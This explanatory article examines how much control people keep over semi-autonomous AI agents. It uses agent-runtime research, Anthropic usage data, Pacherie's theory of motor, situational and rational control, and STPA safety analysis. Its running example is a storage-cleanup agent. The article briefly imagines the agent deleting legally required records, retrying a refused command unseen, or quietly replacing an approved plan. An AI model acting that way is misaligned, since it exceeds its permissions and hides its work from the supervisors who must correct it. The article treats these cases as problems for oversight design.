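# What control human supervisors retain over semi-autonomous AI agents

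## What is a semi-autonomous AI agent, and what does supervising one involve?

A semi-autonomous AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions toward a goal a person has set, while that person can still direct, correct or stop it. The agent's supervisor is the person who sets the task and watches over the work. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with ordinary software that can run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages. Programmers were the first to adopt them. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, analysed about a million actions that agents took through its programming interface. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attributes nearly half of those actions to software engineering and no more than a few per cent to any other field.

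*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) calls systems semi-autonomous when they "retain some level of human control", and argues that these offer a better balance of risk and benefit than fully autonomous ones. "Some level" can cover very different kinds of control. A supervisor might be able to halt an agent at any moment without knowing where its plan is heading, or might have reviewed the plan line by line but not be watching when the agent departs from it.

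Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its bill for cloud storage (disk space rented in someone else's data centre) by 20% this month while keeping every record the law requires. The agent issues a command to delete a folder of old server logs, and the command must name only that folder. The same afternoon, the finance team is copying files from that folder for an audit. The two parts of the instruction also conflict, because deleting the oldest files is the easiest way to save money, but some of them are tax records that the company must keep for years.

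### The working loop

Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a small agent called Ark to show the parts that larger commercial agents share. Applied to the storage job, its cycle would run like this:

1. The software assembles a text for the model. The text contains standing instructions (the system prompt, which describes the model's role, its tools and its limits), the goal, and a record of what the agent has done so far. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the software sends all of this again every time.
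2. The model returns some reasoning and a request for a tool. It might break the goal into parts (find what costs most, find what nobody uses, check what the law protects) and request a list of all folders with their sizes.
3. The software runs the tool and adds the output to the record.
4. The model processes the longer record, revises the plan where the output calls for it, and requests the next tool. The cycle repeats until the model's request is "finish" or the software reaches a maximum number of rounds.

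In Ark this loop takes 18 lines of code. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and several open-source agents run the same cycle of planning, acting, observing and revising, according to *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), an evaluation of agents on questions about cloud security. In the evaluation, Claude Code and Codex had read-only credentials for a cloud environment and the provider's command-line interface, a program that carries out typed instructions. The storage agent needs the same interface, but its credentials must also let it make changes. Neither Claude Code nor Codex keeps a model of the environment between questions, and time and the number of rounds limit how much they can inspect, so on a large job they pick a subset. If the company has forty thousand folders, the storage agent will open only a subset that it, rather than the supervisor, has chosen.

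*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes semi-autonomous agents as a learned core that produces text, coupled to an engineered runtime that turns the text into actions. The model affects the world only through the runtime, which holds the list of tools, the permissions, and the rules for retrying and stopping. Most of the code that programmers write is for the runtime. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an analysis in which about 1.6% of Claude Code's codebase is AI decision logic and the rest is the machinery around it. This figure is weak evidence of where the agent's decisions come from, because the codebase doesn't include the language model.

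The split matters for supervision because a model may not follow a limit written into its prompt, whereas a limit built into the runtime holds whatever the model writes. Ark's model sometimes proposed changes to files it had never read, so Valente added a line to the system prompt telling it to read each file first. Two other models that Valente had tried earlier did poorly on tasks that required strict adherence to the agent's protocol. By contrast, if the storage agent's credentials do not permit deletion in the folder of tax records, a command to delete those records fails, barring a flaw in the software that checks credentials.

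Approval requests, where an agent stops and asks the supervisor for permission to continue, are part of the runtime too. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, places them between the model's request for a sensitive tool and the tool's execution, and lists the step as optional. Claude Code's permission rules can allow an action, deny it or require the agent to ask first, and denials take precedence. Claude Code also has an "auto mode" in which, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven agents, found three layers of checks in Claude Code: fixed patterns, a language model that classifies risk, and then a dialogue with a person. Codex has four, including a language model that reviews approval requests. An approval recorded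 in an agent's log may therefore have come from a model rather than a person.

### Authority, control and the sense of control

Authority is the right to decide. Control is the ability to keep an action on course, which requires noticing where it is going, choosing a correction and making the correction take effect. The sense of control is the feeling of having this ability. The three usually occur together in ordinary action, which may be why people confuse them. For example, someone pouring tea at home has the right to pour it, can steer the pot, and feels that she can.

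A person supervising an agent can have authority over its actions without controlling them. The storage company's head of IT has the authority to forbid any deletion, but if the agent deletes the log folder at two in the morning and she reads about it at nine, she had no control over that deletion. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) draws a similar distinction between governance, which covers who authorised an act and who may question it afterwards, and oversight, which covers when the agent may proceed, pause, ask or stop. On this view, a person "in the loop" who arrives after the consequential change, or who gets the wrong evidence, has no meaningful control. Conversely, a technician on the night shift may hold the password that halts the agent but have no say in which records the company keeps.

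The feeling of control is harder to define because the phrase covers two experiences, as the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie (2007) points out in *The Sense of Control and the Sense of Agency*. One is feeling in control, which is strongest when everything happens as expected. The other is feeling that one has to exert control, which comes with effort when something disrupts the action. Pacherie explains the feeling of being in control by comparisons between predicted and actual results in three kinds of control: motor, situational and rational. She treats this feeling as one component of the sense of agency, the experience of being the author of an action and its effects.

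If that account applies to supervision, a supervisor who expects the storage bill to fall and sees it falling will feel in control, even if the savings came from deleting tax records without her knowledge. Pacherie's account concerns a person's own physical actions, so applying it to someone who only watches is a hypothesis. But the neuroscience of action supports the general point that the feeling can be mistaken. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, describes people feeling that they have done things they have not done, and failing to feel responsible for things they have done. A supervisor could also underestimate her control. If the storage provider keeps deleted files recoverable for thirty days and she does not know it, she will believe a bad deletion is final while she can still undo it.

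### From operating machines to supervising them

Engineers studied the supervision of semi-autonomous machines long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators, with particular attention to "human supervisory control of semiautonomous systems". Sheridan's framework later came to cover aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. As automation grows, the person stops working the controls from moment to moment and takes on tasks before, during and after the machine's run. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this change as a shift from operator to supervisor. Sheridan divided the supervisor's role into five functions: planning (settling goals, constraints and strategy), teaching (turning the plan into instructions), monitoring,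 intervening, and learning from the outcome for the next round. The new role brought new difficulties, including declining attention in people who monitor machines.

Sheridan's machines largely carried out goals or instructions that a person had specified, while an AI agent works out much of how to do a task itself. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked whether Sheridan's five functions still fit. They watched 19 experienced developers use their usual coding agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes, then had each developer diagram the supervision they had done. They identified seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand, and update assets (the reusable guidance that carries over to later tasks). Unlike Sheridan's functions, these include waiting as a separate stage. The list roughly follows the order of the developers' work, and it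 puts teaching after review, once the agent has produced something to correct, whereas Sheridan put teaching before the machine starts.

The two schemes may resemble each other partly because the researchers introduced Sheridan's framework to the participants before they drew anything, though they said nobody had to follow it. The task also lasted only 40 minutes, so it cannot reveal much about supervising a job that runs for days. Park and colleagues applied the seven stages to developers' discussions on Reddit and found people struggling to keep an agent's behaviour in line with their intent and to keep understanding its work. In response, some put most of their effort into planning, and others gave part of the supervision to other agents.

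### Five roles for the user

An agent's designers partly decide how much of the planning and deciding falls to the person. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without user involvement, and they separate this from capability. By their definition, a simple agent that runs calculations in the background all day, unsupervised, has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every action.

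Mitchell and colleagues instead rate agents by how much of the program's course the model determines. In their table, people still choose which functions a multi-step agent has, while the system chooses which to run, when and how. At the top level, the model creates and executes new code, and the system is in control. In the text around the table, they use "fully autonomous" more narrowly, only for code that goes beyond predefined constraints. The same agent can rank differently on the two scales. For example, a storage agent that writes its own clean-up script but asks before running each line belongs near the top of Mitchell's table and low on Feng's scale. Feng's scale is more useful for judging what a supervisor can still do, because it is based on the person's involvement.

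Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels of agent autonomy by the role the agent's design leaves to the user. They use "operator" for a user who does most of the work, whereas older automation research uses it for anyone who runs or watches over a machine.

| Role of the user | Who plans | Who decides | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user | The user; the agent acts only on request or after approval | Run the whole workflow |
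| Collaborator | Both | Each on their own tasks, with the user able to overrule | Edit the plan and the work directly; take over at any time |
| Consultant | The agent, with feedback from the user | Mostly the agent, after consultation | Comment, request changes, pause; possibly no means of taking over |
| Approver | The agent, which displays the plan for information | The agent, except at obstacles it cannot resolve and at consequential actions | Approve or reject; supply passwords |
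| Observer | The agent | The agent | Read the logs; shut the agent off |

On the storage job, an operator would go through the folders herself and occasionally ask the agent to summarise one or suggest a command. A collaborator would rewrite parts of the draft plan, keep the legally sensitive folders for herself and leave the server logs to the agent. A consultant could tell the agent that finance is in the middle of an audit, and the agent would revise the plan to allow for it. An approver would specify beforehand that deletions need her consent, then approve or reject each one. An observer could press the off-switch, but if she didn't do so in time, she would find out from the log what the agent had deleted. The off-switch meets the condition that she "can still stop it", but Feng and colleagues call an agent at this level fully autonomous, and it is at best a borderline case of a semi-autonomous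 agent.

A consultant sees the agent's plan while it is still open to revision. An approver may see the same plan, but the agent does not ask her opinion of it and gives her a proposal to decide on that it has already settled on. She can refuse every deletion on the list, but nobody asks her whether deleting files is the right way to save money, when moving them to cheaper storage might be enough.

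The same product can put a person in several of these roles, depending on its settings and the person's habits. Claude Code by default asks its user to approve each action. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share exceeds 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. A turn is one stretch of work, from the moment the agent starts until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the rate of interruptions does not show whether they came in time, or how many things went wrong without one.

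Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. When the agent stops on its own, it offers the user a choice between approaches 35% of the time and asks for approval or confirmation 11% of the time. Across Anthropic's programming interface, 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude made these classifications from a partial view of each customer's system, so the figures may omit some human review.

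## What are motor, situational and rational control?

The terms motor, situational and rational control come from Pacherie's work on how people control their own actions, and they could help distinguish the kinds of control that different supervisors keep. That work belongs to an old debate in the philosophy of action about the difference between raising one's arm and one's arm going up. A common answer is that when someone raises their arm, an intention causes the movement. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, repeat a case in which that answer fails. A man intends to kneel and propose marriage, but when he reaches his beloved, emotion makes his legs give way and he sinks to his knees. His intention caused the movement he had in mind, but he collapsed rather than knelt. On their view, he lacked a further kind of intention, one that guides the movement itself.

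### Three levels of intention

Philosophers such as John Searle and Michael Bratman had already distinguished the intention a person forms in advance from the one she has while acting. In *The phenomenology of action*, Pacherie (2008) objects that such theories tend to treat the earlier intention as finished once the later one is in place. Her model has three levels of intention, and the higher levels keep working while the lower ones carry out the action. In 2007 she called the levels future-directed, present-directed and motor intentions. In later papers she renamed the first two distal and proximal intentions, because the old names could suggest that they differ only in timing.

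Pacherie's example is getting a drink of water. The distal intention represents this act in the abstract, as drinking rather than eating and as water rather than milk. It need not specify a particular glass, so a person can form it long before she is near a kitchen. The parts of the plan should be consistent with one another, and the plan should be consistent with her beliefs about the world and her other plans. People often fail to meet these demands, which Pacherie treats as standards for a good intention rather than conditions for having one.

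The proximal intention applies the plan to a particular place and moment, such as reaching for this glass now. The motor intention then sets the details of the movement, such as how wide to open the hand. Even these details depend on the purpose, as people grasp a cup differently to drink from it than to turn it upside down.

Going to the kitchen is a means at the distal level but a goal at the proximal level, where the means are movements. A person can therefore lose one goal and keep the other. Pacherie describes standing in the kitchen and wondering why she went there, while still knowing that she meant to go there. An onlooker also cannot always infer the distal intention from what someone is doing. In an example Pacherie borrows from the philosopher Kevin Falvey, a man sitting on the sofa with a newspaper turns down a walk, saying that he is making bread. He is telling the truth, because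 he is waiting for the dough to rise.

Some actions do not involve every level of intention. A driver on a familiar road changes gear without forming a conscious intention, and an action decided on the spot may need no separate distal intention. A person can also notice a routine action halfway through and decide to continue, and a proximal intention then takes over control of a movement it did not start.

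### What each kind of control checks

Distal intentions exert rational control, which Pacherie, following Buekens, Maesen and Vanmechelen, divides into tracking control and collateral control. Tracking control means making sure that each step has succeeded before starting the next, and revising the plan when something unforeseen blocks it, as when someone finds the tap dry and goes out to buy a bottle of water. Collateral control means watching for side effects, then changing the method or abandoning the action if they are bad enough, as when she leaves the tap alone because the noise of the pipes would wake a baby. Both serve to keep the way a person carries out an action in line with her reasons for it and with her values, policies and other commitments.

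Situational control belongs to proximal intentions. It also involves tracking and side effects, but only for the immediate goal and the situation as the person currently perceives it. If a hot pan is beside the glass, she reaches around it. This control works at the speed of conscious perception and thought, so it depends on the pace of the action. A tennis player returning a serve has hardly any time to choose an adjustment, whereas someone crossing a kitchen has plenty.

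Motor control consists of the fine, fast corrections that keep the hand on its path, and it's mostly automatic.

Rational and situational control differ in what the person checks the action against. Suppose a woman is due for surgery and has agreed to drink nothing beforehand. To realize that she shouldn't be drinking, she has to compare the action with a commitment she made elsewhere, because she can't learn this from anything in the kitchen, however carefully she attends to the glass, the tap and the pan.

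### Predicting and comparing

Pacherie's account of how control works starts from a theory of movement that neuroscientists adapted from engineering. Its main parts are internal models, which represent how a body or its surroundings behave. Suppose that the woman's hand is at her side and she wants it around the glass. An inverse model takes the current state and the desired state, and works out the muscle commands that would lead from one to the other. A copy of those commands goes to a forward model, which predicts what she will see and feel if her muscles carry them out. Comparators, mechanisms that register the difference between two signals, then make three comparisons:

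- **Desired and predicted state.** This comparison can take place before the eyes and skin have reported anything, which matters because sensory feedback is slow. If the predicted movement would miss the glass, the inverse model can change the command early. The same comparison lets a person rehearse an action without performing it.
- **Predicted and actual state.** A mismatch here can improve the forward model. It also helps to separate the sensations a person causes by moving from those caused by changes in the world.
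- **Desired and actual state.** This difference trains the inverse model, and so it is important for learning through practice.

Pacherie proposes that the two higher levels work similarly. At the distal level, the inverse model would be practical reasoning from a goal to the steps that could achieve it. The forward model would predict the results of those steps from the person's general knowledge of objects, living things and other people, and from what she knows of her own desires and values. The comparison would be between discrete statements ("the glass is full", "the glass is empty") rather than continuous quantities such as the angle of an elbow.

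| Control | Intention | What is compared during the action | What the person notices when there is a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Distal | The expected and actual results of each step in the plan | That something is wrong, and possibly what |
| Situational | Proximal | The expected and actual perceptible effects of the action | That something is wrong, and possibly what |
| Motor | Motor | The expected and actual sensory consequences of the movement | Nothing if the error is small; if it is large, only that something is wrong |

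The evidence is weaker for the higher rows of this table. Experiments on reaching and pointing support the bottom row. For plans, Pacherie relies mainly on the argument that there is "no good reason" to confine internal models to movement. That may be right, but nobody has identified a comparator for plans the way researchers have modelled one for the arm. At the distal level, the theory so far adds little to the ordinary observation that people expect certain results from their plans and notice when they don't get them.

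### What people notice about their own movements

Pacherie's claim that motor corrections usually escape awareness comes largely from an experiment by Fourneret and Jeannerod. Participants used a stylus to draw a straight line towards a target. They could not see their hand, only the line on a screen, and a computer skewed the line left or right by an amount that grew from trial to trial. They compensated accurately, but when asked afterwards which way their hand had gone, they gave the direction of the line on the screen. They noticed the problem and started correcting on purpose only when the skew passed about 14 degrees on average, and even then they misjudged what their hand was doing.

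Pacherie concludes that the motor system corrects the errors it can, and that control passes up to the proximal level when it fails. The 2008 version adds that if deliberate correction also fails, control returns to the distal intention and the person revises the plan.

It is less clear which mismatch alerts people. Jeannerod and his colleagues thought that participants noticed a conflict between the movement they saw and the movement they felt. Pacherie thinks they noticed a conflict between what they expected to see and what they saw. She cites a study in which Anthony Marcel vibrated a tendon at the elbow, which makes people misjudge where their arm is. Some participants believed they had to move right to reach a light when they had to move left. Their arms correctly went left, but 60 to 70% of them afterwards drew a movement to the right. Pacherie argues that if people can overlook such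 a large mismatch between expected and felt movement, a smaller conflict involving felt movement probably did not alert Jeannerod's participants. The comparison is only suggestive, because the vibration had already distorted what Marcel's participants could feel.

Another experiment shows motor control working against a person's own intention. Pisella, Arzi and Rossetti asked people to point at a green target, to follow it if it jumped, and to stop if it changed colour. When the target jumped and changed colour at once, people whose movements lasted roughly 200 to 290 milliseconds followed it to its new position instead of stopping. Pacherie notes that this surprised and frustrated them. The motor system had responded to the new position before the instruction to stop could take effect.

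### When the levels come apart

Since each kind of control involves its own comparison, a person can have one without another. Pacherie points out that perfect situational control will not achieve the overall goal if the plan was bad, and that a person may achieve her goal even with rough situational control. In the water example, a woman might walk to the kitchen, take the glass and turn the tap without fumbling, but get no water because the building's supply is off for the day, as posted in the hall. Or she might knock the glass over, spill half of what she pours and still get her drink.

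Pacherie describes the feeling of being in control as the weighted result of the comparisons at all three levels, which can conflict. Pacherie does not give the weights, so the theory cannot predict how much in control the woman with the dry tap feels on her way to the kitchen. It does suggest why she may feel in control until the last moment, since each step goes as expected and the mismatch appears only when no water comes out.

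Taken literally, the 2007 comparison between predicted and actual states implies that a driver whose car is sliding on ice towards a hedge should feel in control if he predicts the collision exactly, though he may feel no control at all. The 2008 version adds the desired state, so a person feels in control only when the outcome matches both what she expected and what she wanted. It also handles the opposite case better. A beginner at tennis may hit the ball where she wanted and still feel little control, because she couldn't have predicted that it would go there.

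Pacherie concludes that the experience of acting is generally reliable, because it comes from processes closely connected with those that control action. It can still mislead people when events match their predictions by luck.

The feeling of having to exert control depends on how many corrections a person makes to close the gap between prediction and outcome. The effort can be physical, as in lifting a heavy box, or mental, as in reading in a noisy room. If she knows beforehand that the box is heavier than it looks, she prepares the extra force, and the effort becomes part of what she intends. If the weight surprises her, she has to make corrections during the lift. Usually, the more a person feels in control, the less she feels that she must exert it, but Pacherie distinguishes the two feelings because they contribute differently to the sense of agency. When an action goes smoothly, the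 result is exactly what the person intended, but she meets no resistance that would make her notice she is acting. When she struggles, the result matches her intention less closely, but she is more aware of acting.

A person can also exert control without the usual feeling of effort. Naccache and colleagues studied a woman, RMB, with damage to the left frontal part of her brain. She took the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word, even when the word names a different colour. Healthy people find the conflicting words tiring, and their skin conductance rises. RMB controlled her responses normally but felt no effort, although she could explain why a given word ought to be hard. The case shows that this is possible, but one patient cannot establish how the feeling of effort arises in everyone else.

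### How the model changed by 2019

Mylopoulos and Pacherie keep the three levels, set aside the question of felt agency, and revise the account of how the levels communicate. Following the philosopher Daniel Burnston, they argue that the proximal intention biases the motor intention, rejecting a simple reading of the earlier model in which it determines the motor intention's content. An intention to pick up a cup leaves open the grip, the force and the angle of approach, which depend on the cup's size, weight and position. The intention makes some movements more likely, and perception and context select among them. Attention probably helps by picking out the object whose features will shape the movement.

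They also give up the idea that motor representations are isolated from the rest of the mind. The original model drew heavily on David Milner and Melvyn Goodale's theory that one visual system serves conscious perception and another guides action. On that theory, what a person knows about an object has little effect on the system for action. McIntosh and Lashley tested this with two brands of matchbox familiar to British shoppers, one 25% larger than the other, and with replicas in the wrong sizes. People opened their hands wider for a shrunken replica of the larger brand than for an ordinary box of the smaller brand, though both were the same size, so knowledge of the brand had influenced their grip. This fits a model in which a person's purposes shape how she grasps a cup, which would be hard to explain if the motor system had no access to those purposes.

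It remains unclear how an intention, which is made up of concepts, can guide a movement that the motor system represents in a very different format. Butterfill and Sinigaglia suggest that the intention points to a motor representation, much as someone can point to a line on a map and say "follow that route". Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that the speaker must already know which line to point to. Their solution adds motor schemas, which store the features shared by many performances of an action (the order of its parts, their relative speed and force) and leave the rest open. The schema for reaching, for instance, does not specify the distance to the target or the angle of the elbow. People acquire a schema by performing the action, so a figure skating fan can have a clear idea of a triple salchow but be unable to perform one. Joshua Shepherd proposes instead that some intentions have both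 formats, and Mylopoulos and Pacherie do not settle the dispute.

The 2019 version therefore makes rational control looser than it might have seemed. Even within one person, the distal intention only narrows the options for what the hand does, and processes that the person does not oversee in detail determine much of the rest.

### Do intentions do the controlling?

Chiara Brozzo objects that motor intentions are not really intentions. She argues that an intention should be open to consciousness and connected with the person's other beliefs and desires, so that it can be consistent with them. Motor intentions meet these conditions poorly. Mylopoulos and Pacherie answer that motor intentions meet the demand for consistency indirectly, because higher-level proximal intentions constrain them and the three levels of monitoring normally catch errors. In the experiment with the jumping target,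 the hand briefly did what the person had decided against. Mylopoulos and Pacherie's reply can allow for this lapse, since it only has to exclude systematic conflict.

In Pacherie's account, proximal intentions start an action, guide it and monitor it, but arguably they do less than that. Eight sprinters can all intend to run when the gun fires and still leave the blocks at different times, so something other than the content of the intention seems to control the start. Fine corrections happen too fast for any conscious intention to make them. Monitoring is also a separate skill, since a cook who knows a recipe by heart and fully intends to follow it can still lose track of whether the salt has gone in.

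These points suggest a different division, in which general intentions specify ends, "practical intentions" specify means, and separate mechanisms start the action, monitor it and correct its details. Timing no longer distinguishes the two kinds of intention, since a person can hold both throughout the action.

Pacherie can accept much of this. She already assigns the fast corrections to the motor level, so the disagreement there is mostly about whether to call what happens at that level an intention. Her 2008 account of how an action starts is also close to the alternative. She speculates that an inhibitory process holds back a prepared movement until its predicted result matches the goal. The proximal intention would then supply the goal, and a separate process would release the movement.

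The cook's mistake shows a different problem, with monitoring, that changing the labels won't fix. He has the right intention but lacks control, because he doesn't know the actual state of the dish and so can't compare it with what he expects. Control at a given level therefore requires an intention at that level, information about how things are going, and the ability to attend to that information. The division between motor, situational and rational control survives this objection, because it can be based on what each kind of control checks, whichever mechanism does the checking. The claim that the intention itself does the checking is harder to defend.

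### Does a comparator produce the feeling of agency?

Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, doubt that comparators explain the feeling of agency at all. They trace the idea to 1950, when von Holst and Mittelstaedt, and independently Sperry, proposed a mechanism that cancels the sensations an animal causes by its own movements. Donald MacKay later objected that exact cancellation would require implausible precision. It would also predict that a person running a finger over a smooth, still surface feels no surface, when in fact she feels one that isn't moving. From the late 1970s, researchers on schizophrenia used the mechanism to explain why some patients experience their own movements as someone else's. Christensen and Grünbaum found no explicit link between the mechanism and the sense of agency before 2005.

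They argue that researchers conflated two feelings. The narrow sense of agency is the feeling of moving one's finger. The broad sense includes the feeling of making something happen in the world, such as ringing a doorbell. A forward model that works from motor commands could plausibly predict how the finger will feel. But the commands are the same whether the button rings a bell or turns on a lamp, so to know what to expect, the person also needs beliefs about the button or experience with it. In their view, the standard experiments on agency, including those on intentional binding, test only the broad sense.

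Christensen and Grünbaum directly tested the comparator model of the narrow sense. If a movement feels voluntary because predicted and actual feedback match, then under some conditions a person whose body is moved passively should feel that she moved it herself. They could not produce this illusion in two experiments with healthy participants. They acknowledge that null results demonstrate nothing by themselves, but think that advocates of the comparator model now have to explain why the illusion is so hard to induce. They find a rival model simpler, in which the motor command, or a copy of it, is enough to produce the feeling of moving, and a mismatch can at most modify that feeling.

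Two features of Pacherie's account weaken this objection. First, it never relied on a single comparator, as Christensen and Grünbaum themselves point out. At the proximal and distal levels, its predictions come from perception, memory and beliefs, so it doesn't need to predict a doorbell from motor commands. But this makes the higher-level "models" so general that the theory explains little about how they work. Second, the sense of agency on her account includes a sense of initiation, the feeling of having started to move in accordance with one's intention. Passive movement may lack that feeling, however well the feedback matches.

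Pacherie has some evidence that initiation and control are separate. A colleague told her of patients with schizophrenia who moved a cursor on a screen. They felt normal agency while they could see the cursor, but a strong sense of alien control once it passed behind an obstacle. This evidence is weak because it is a personal communication and concerns an illness. Still, the failed illusions count mainly against the view that a match is enough to make someone feel like the author of a movement, which she does not hold. If the rival model is right, she would have to revise her account of the bottom level, but her account of how people come to feel in control of an outcome could stand.

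People may also infer that feeling from what they believe they can control. Shultz and colleagues set off the knee-jerk reflex in children and asked whether they had meant to move their leg. Three-year-olds said yes and five-year-olds correctly said no. Presumably the reflex felt the same to both groups, so the older children's answer seems to come from knowing what a reflex is. Pacherie replies that three-year-olds do not yet have the concept of intention and so misunderstand the question. She cites other findings that children of that age call an accident intended if they like how it turned out.

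Her reply defends the comparator, but she concedes that belief plays a role. The experience of control is often faint, and paying attention to it can strengthen it. When motor and situational experience is ambiguous, whether people feel in control may well depend on what they already believe about their control. Supervisors could often be in this position, since they make none of the agent's movements.

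## How can the control a supervisor keeps be written down and tested?

Pacherie analysed how a person controls her own actions. A supervisor makes none of the agent's movements and often did not write its plan, so applying the categories of motor, situational and rational control to her extends the scheme beyond what Pacherie's evidence directly supports. Pacherie also concentrates on the experience of someone absorbed in acting and sets aside the detached awareness of a person who watches herself as an outsider would, which is closer to a supervisor's position.

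The extension is still worth trying because each of the three kinds of control checks something different, and all three checks apply whoever does the work. On the storage job, a command can name the wrong folder, a deletion of the right folder can happen while finance is using the files, and a well-timed deletion can be part of a plan that breaks the law.

No published work seems to have applied all three kinds of control to people who supervise AI agents. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) comes closest. It uses Pacherie's distal, proximal and motor intentions to sort what an AI system could tell its operator about what it is going to do. Pagliari and colleagues aim to restore the operator's sense of control, and they accept that this sense can be illusory. A control specification would instead record what the supervisor can do, regardless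 of how much control she feels she has.

Two other works address closely related questions. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (2021) uses two of Pacherie's levels, the motor and the situational, to model an artificial agent's sense of control over its own actions. A master's thesis by Tiebosch (2024), *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, connects experiments on the sense of agency with the requirement that a system respond to relevant human reasons.

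### When one party plans and another supervises

In the water example, the same woman wants the drink, predicts the next step, sees the result and makes corrections. On the storage job, the supervisor has the goal, but the agent makes the plan and the results go to the agent's runtime, so she can compare only what reaches her. Pagliari and colleagues point out that even two people acting together lack direct access to each other's intentions, motor commands and sensory feedback, so each has to rely more on what they can perceive of the other's actions.

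Within one person, control passes to the level above when a correction fails, as in the experiment with the skewed line. But control passes from an agent to its supervisor only if someone builds in that step. If the storage provider rejects a deletion, the agent may try another command, and the supervisor may never learn of the rejection.

The difference is greatest for commitments that nobody has written down. If the head of IT were clearing out the storage herself, she might remember an email about the audit and leave the folder alone. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* compares this with delegation to an employee, who learns the organisation's plans and values by training and working there. A manager can ask an employee whether he sees why something matters, and correct him if he doesn't. A supervisor cannot rely on such learning or questioning with an agent, so she has to state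 her reasons beforehand in a form the agent can follow and she can later check.

The paper calls this statement a normative agenda. It contains rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions, which specify when the agent must hand a decision back. For the storage job, a constraint might be "delete nothing that another team is using", and an escalation condition might be "ask me if anyone has opened the folder in the past day".

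Economists study a similar problem in principal-agent theory, where one party acts for another and knows more about what it is doing. They usually design incentives for an agent with interests of its own. The paper keeps the structure of delegation but doesn't assume the agent has such interests, and addresses the risk that an AI agent may have dispositions that diverge from the agenda. The supervisor can't offer the storage agent a bonus for keeping the tax records, so she has to detect the divergence or block its effects.

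Finally, a supervisor may not know that an agent has replaced the plan she approved, whereas people usually know when they change their own plans.

### The control specification

A supervisor can write down her position by answering five questions for each kind of control:

1. Who sets the standard that the action has to meet?
2. Can the supervisor predict the agent's next step?
3. What feedback reaches her, and when?
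4. What can she correct?
5. How long does a correction take, compared with how soon the harm becomes irreversible?

The questions adapt the comparisons in Pacherie's model. The desired state becomes the standard, the predicted state becomes the supervisor's expectation of the next step, and the actual state becomes the feedback. The list also includes correction and timing because noticing a mismatch helps only if she can act on it in time.

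A supervisor needs some care to decide which kind of control a step belongs to, because Feng and colleagues leave open where short-term planning ends and long-term planning begins, and she can't find that boundary in an agent's log. Deleting old server logs, like going to the kitchen for water, is both a means to a larger goal, in this case saving money, and a goal in itself, which the agent achieves by issuing commands. The supervisor should therefore write about the same deletion three times, once for each kind of control. For motor control, she considers whether the command removes exactly those files; for situational control, whether this is a good moment to remove them; and for rational control, whether removing them serves the goal and is consistent with the company's other obligations.

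The timing should be stated in numbers. Suppose the agent deletes 50 files per second and stops 8 seconds after the supervisor presses the stop button. The company loses 8 × 50 = 400 files in those 8 seconds. If she also took a minute to notice the problem, the total is 68 × 50 = 3,400 files, and an instant stop would have saved only 400 of them.

These figures are hypothetical, but the method applies generally. The supervisor adds up the time she needs to notice a problem, decide what to do and put the correction into effect, then compares the total with the time left before the harm is permanent. An eight-second stop is far too slow if the first deleted file is the only copy of a tax return, but if the provider keeps deleted files for thirty days, she has little more to do than restore 400 files.

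### The control loop in safety engineering

Safety engineers already use a similar scheme, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to find out how a system could cause harm, including when none of its parts breaks. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives instructions for applying it to real systems. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes its basic unit, a loop in which a controller takes control actions to affect a controlled process and may receive feedback from it. The controller uses the feedback and other information to form a process model, meaning its beliefs about the process, and a control algorithm selects the next control action based on those beliefs.

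If the supervisor is the controller and the agent is the controlled process, most of the control specification fits this loop:

| STPA | Control specification | Storage job |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The supervisor | The head of IT |
| Control action | What she can correct | Approve, refuse, pause, change the instruction |
| Feedback | What reaches her, and when | Approval requests, progress notes, logs, the bill |
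| Process model | What she expects the agent to do next | "It is only deleting server logs" |
| Safety constraint | The standard | Keep every record the law requires |

The agent is also a controller, because it acts on the storage and receives feedback from it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues note in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) that AI can have both roles. The storage job therefore contains two loops, one above the other, and each controller can have false beliefs. The agent may believe that nobody is using the log folder, while the supervisor believes that the agent has checked. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, accidents often occur when a process model is incorrect. Here the supervisor needs a model of the storage and some idea of what the agent has got wrong about it.

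The same notes distinguish four types of unsafe control action. Applied to the supervisor, they would include these mistakes:

- She doesn't pause the agent when finance starts copying files.
- She approves a command that deletes tax records.
- She stops the agent after the folder has gone, or stops it too early, halfway through moving a database that is useless in two halves.
- She lifts a pause before finance has finished, or keeps it in place until the month ends without any savings.

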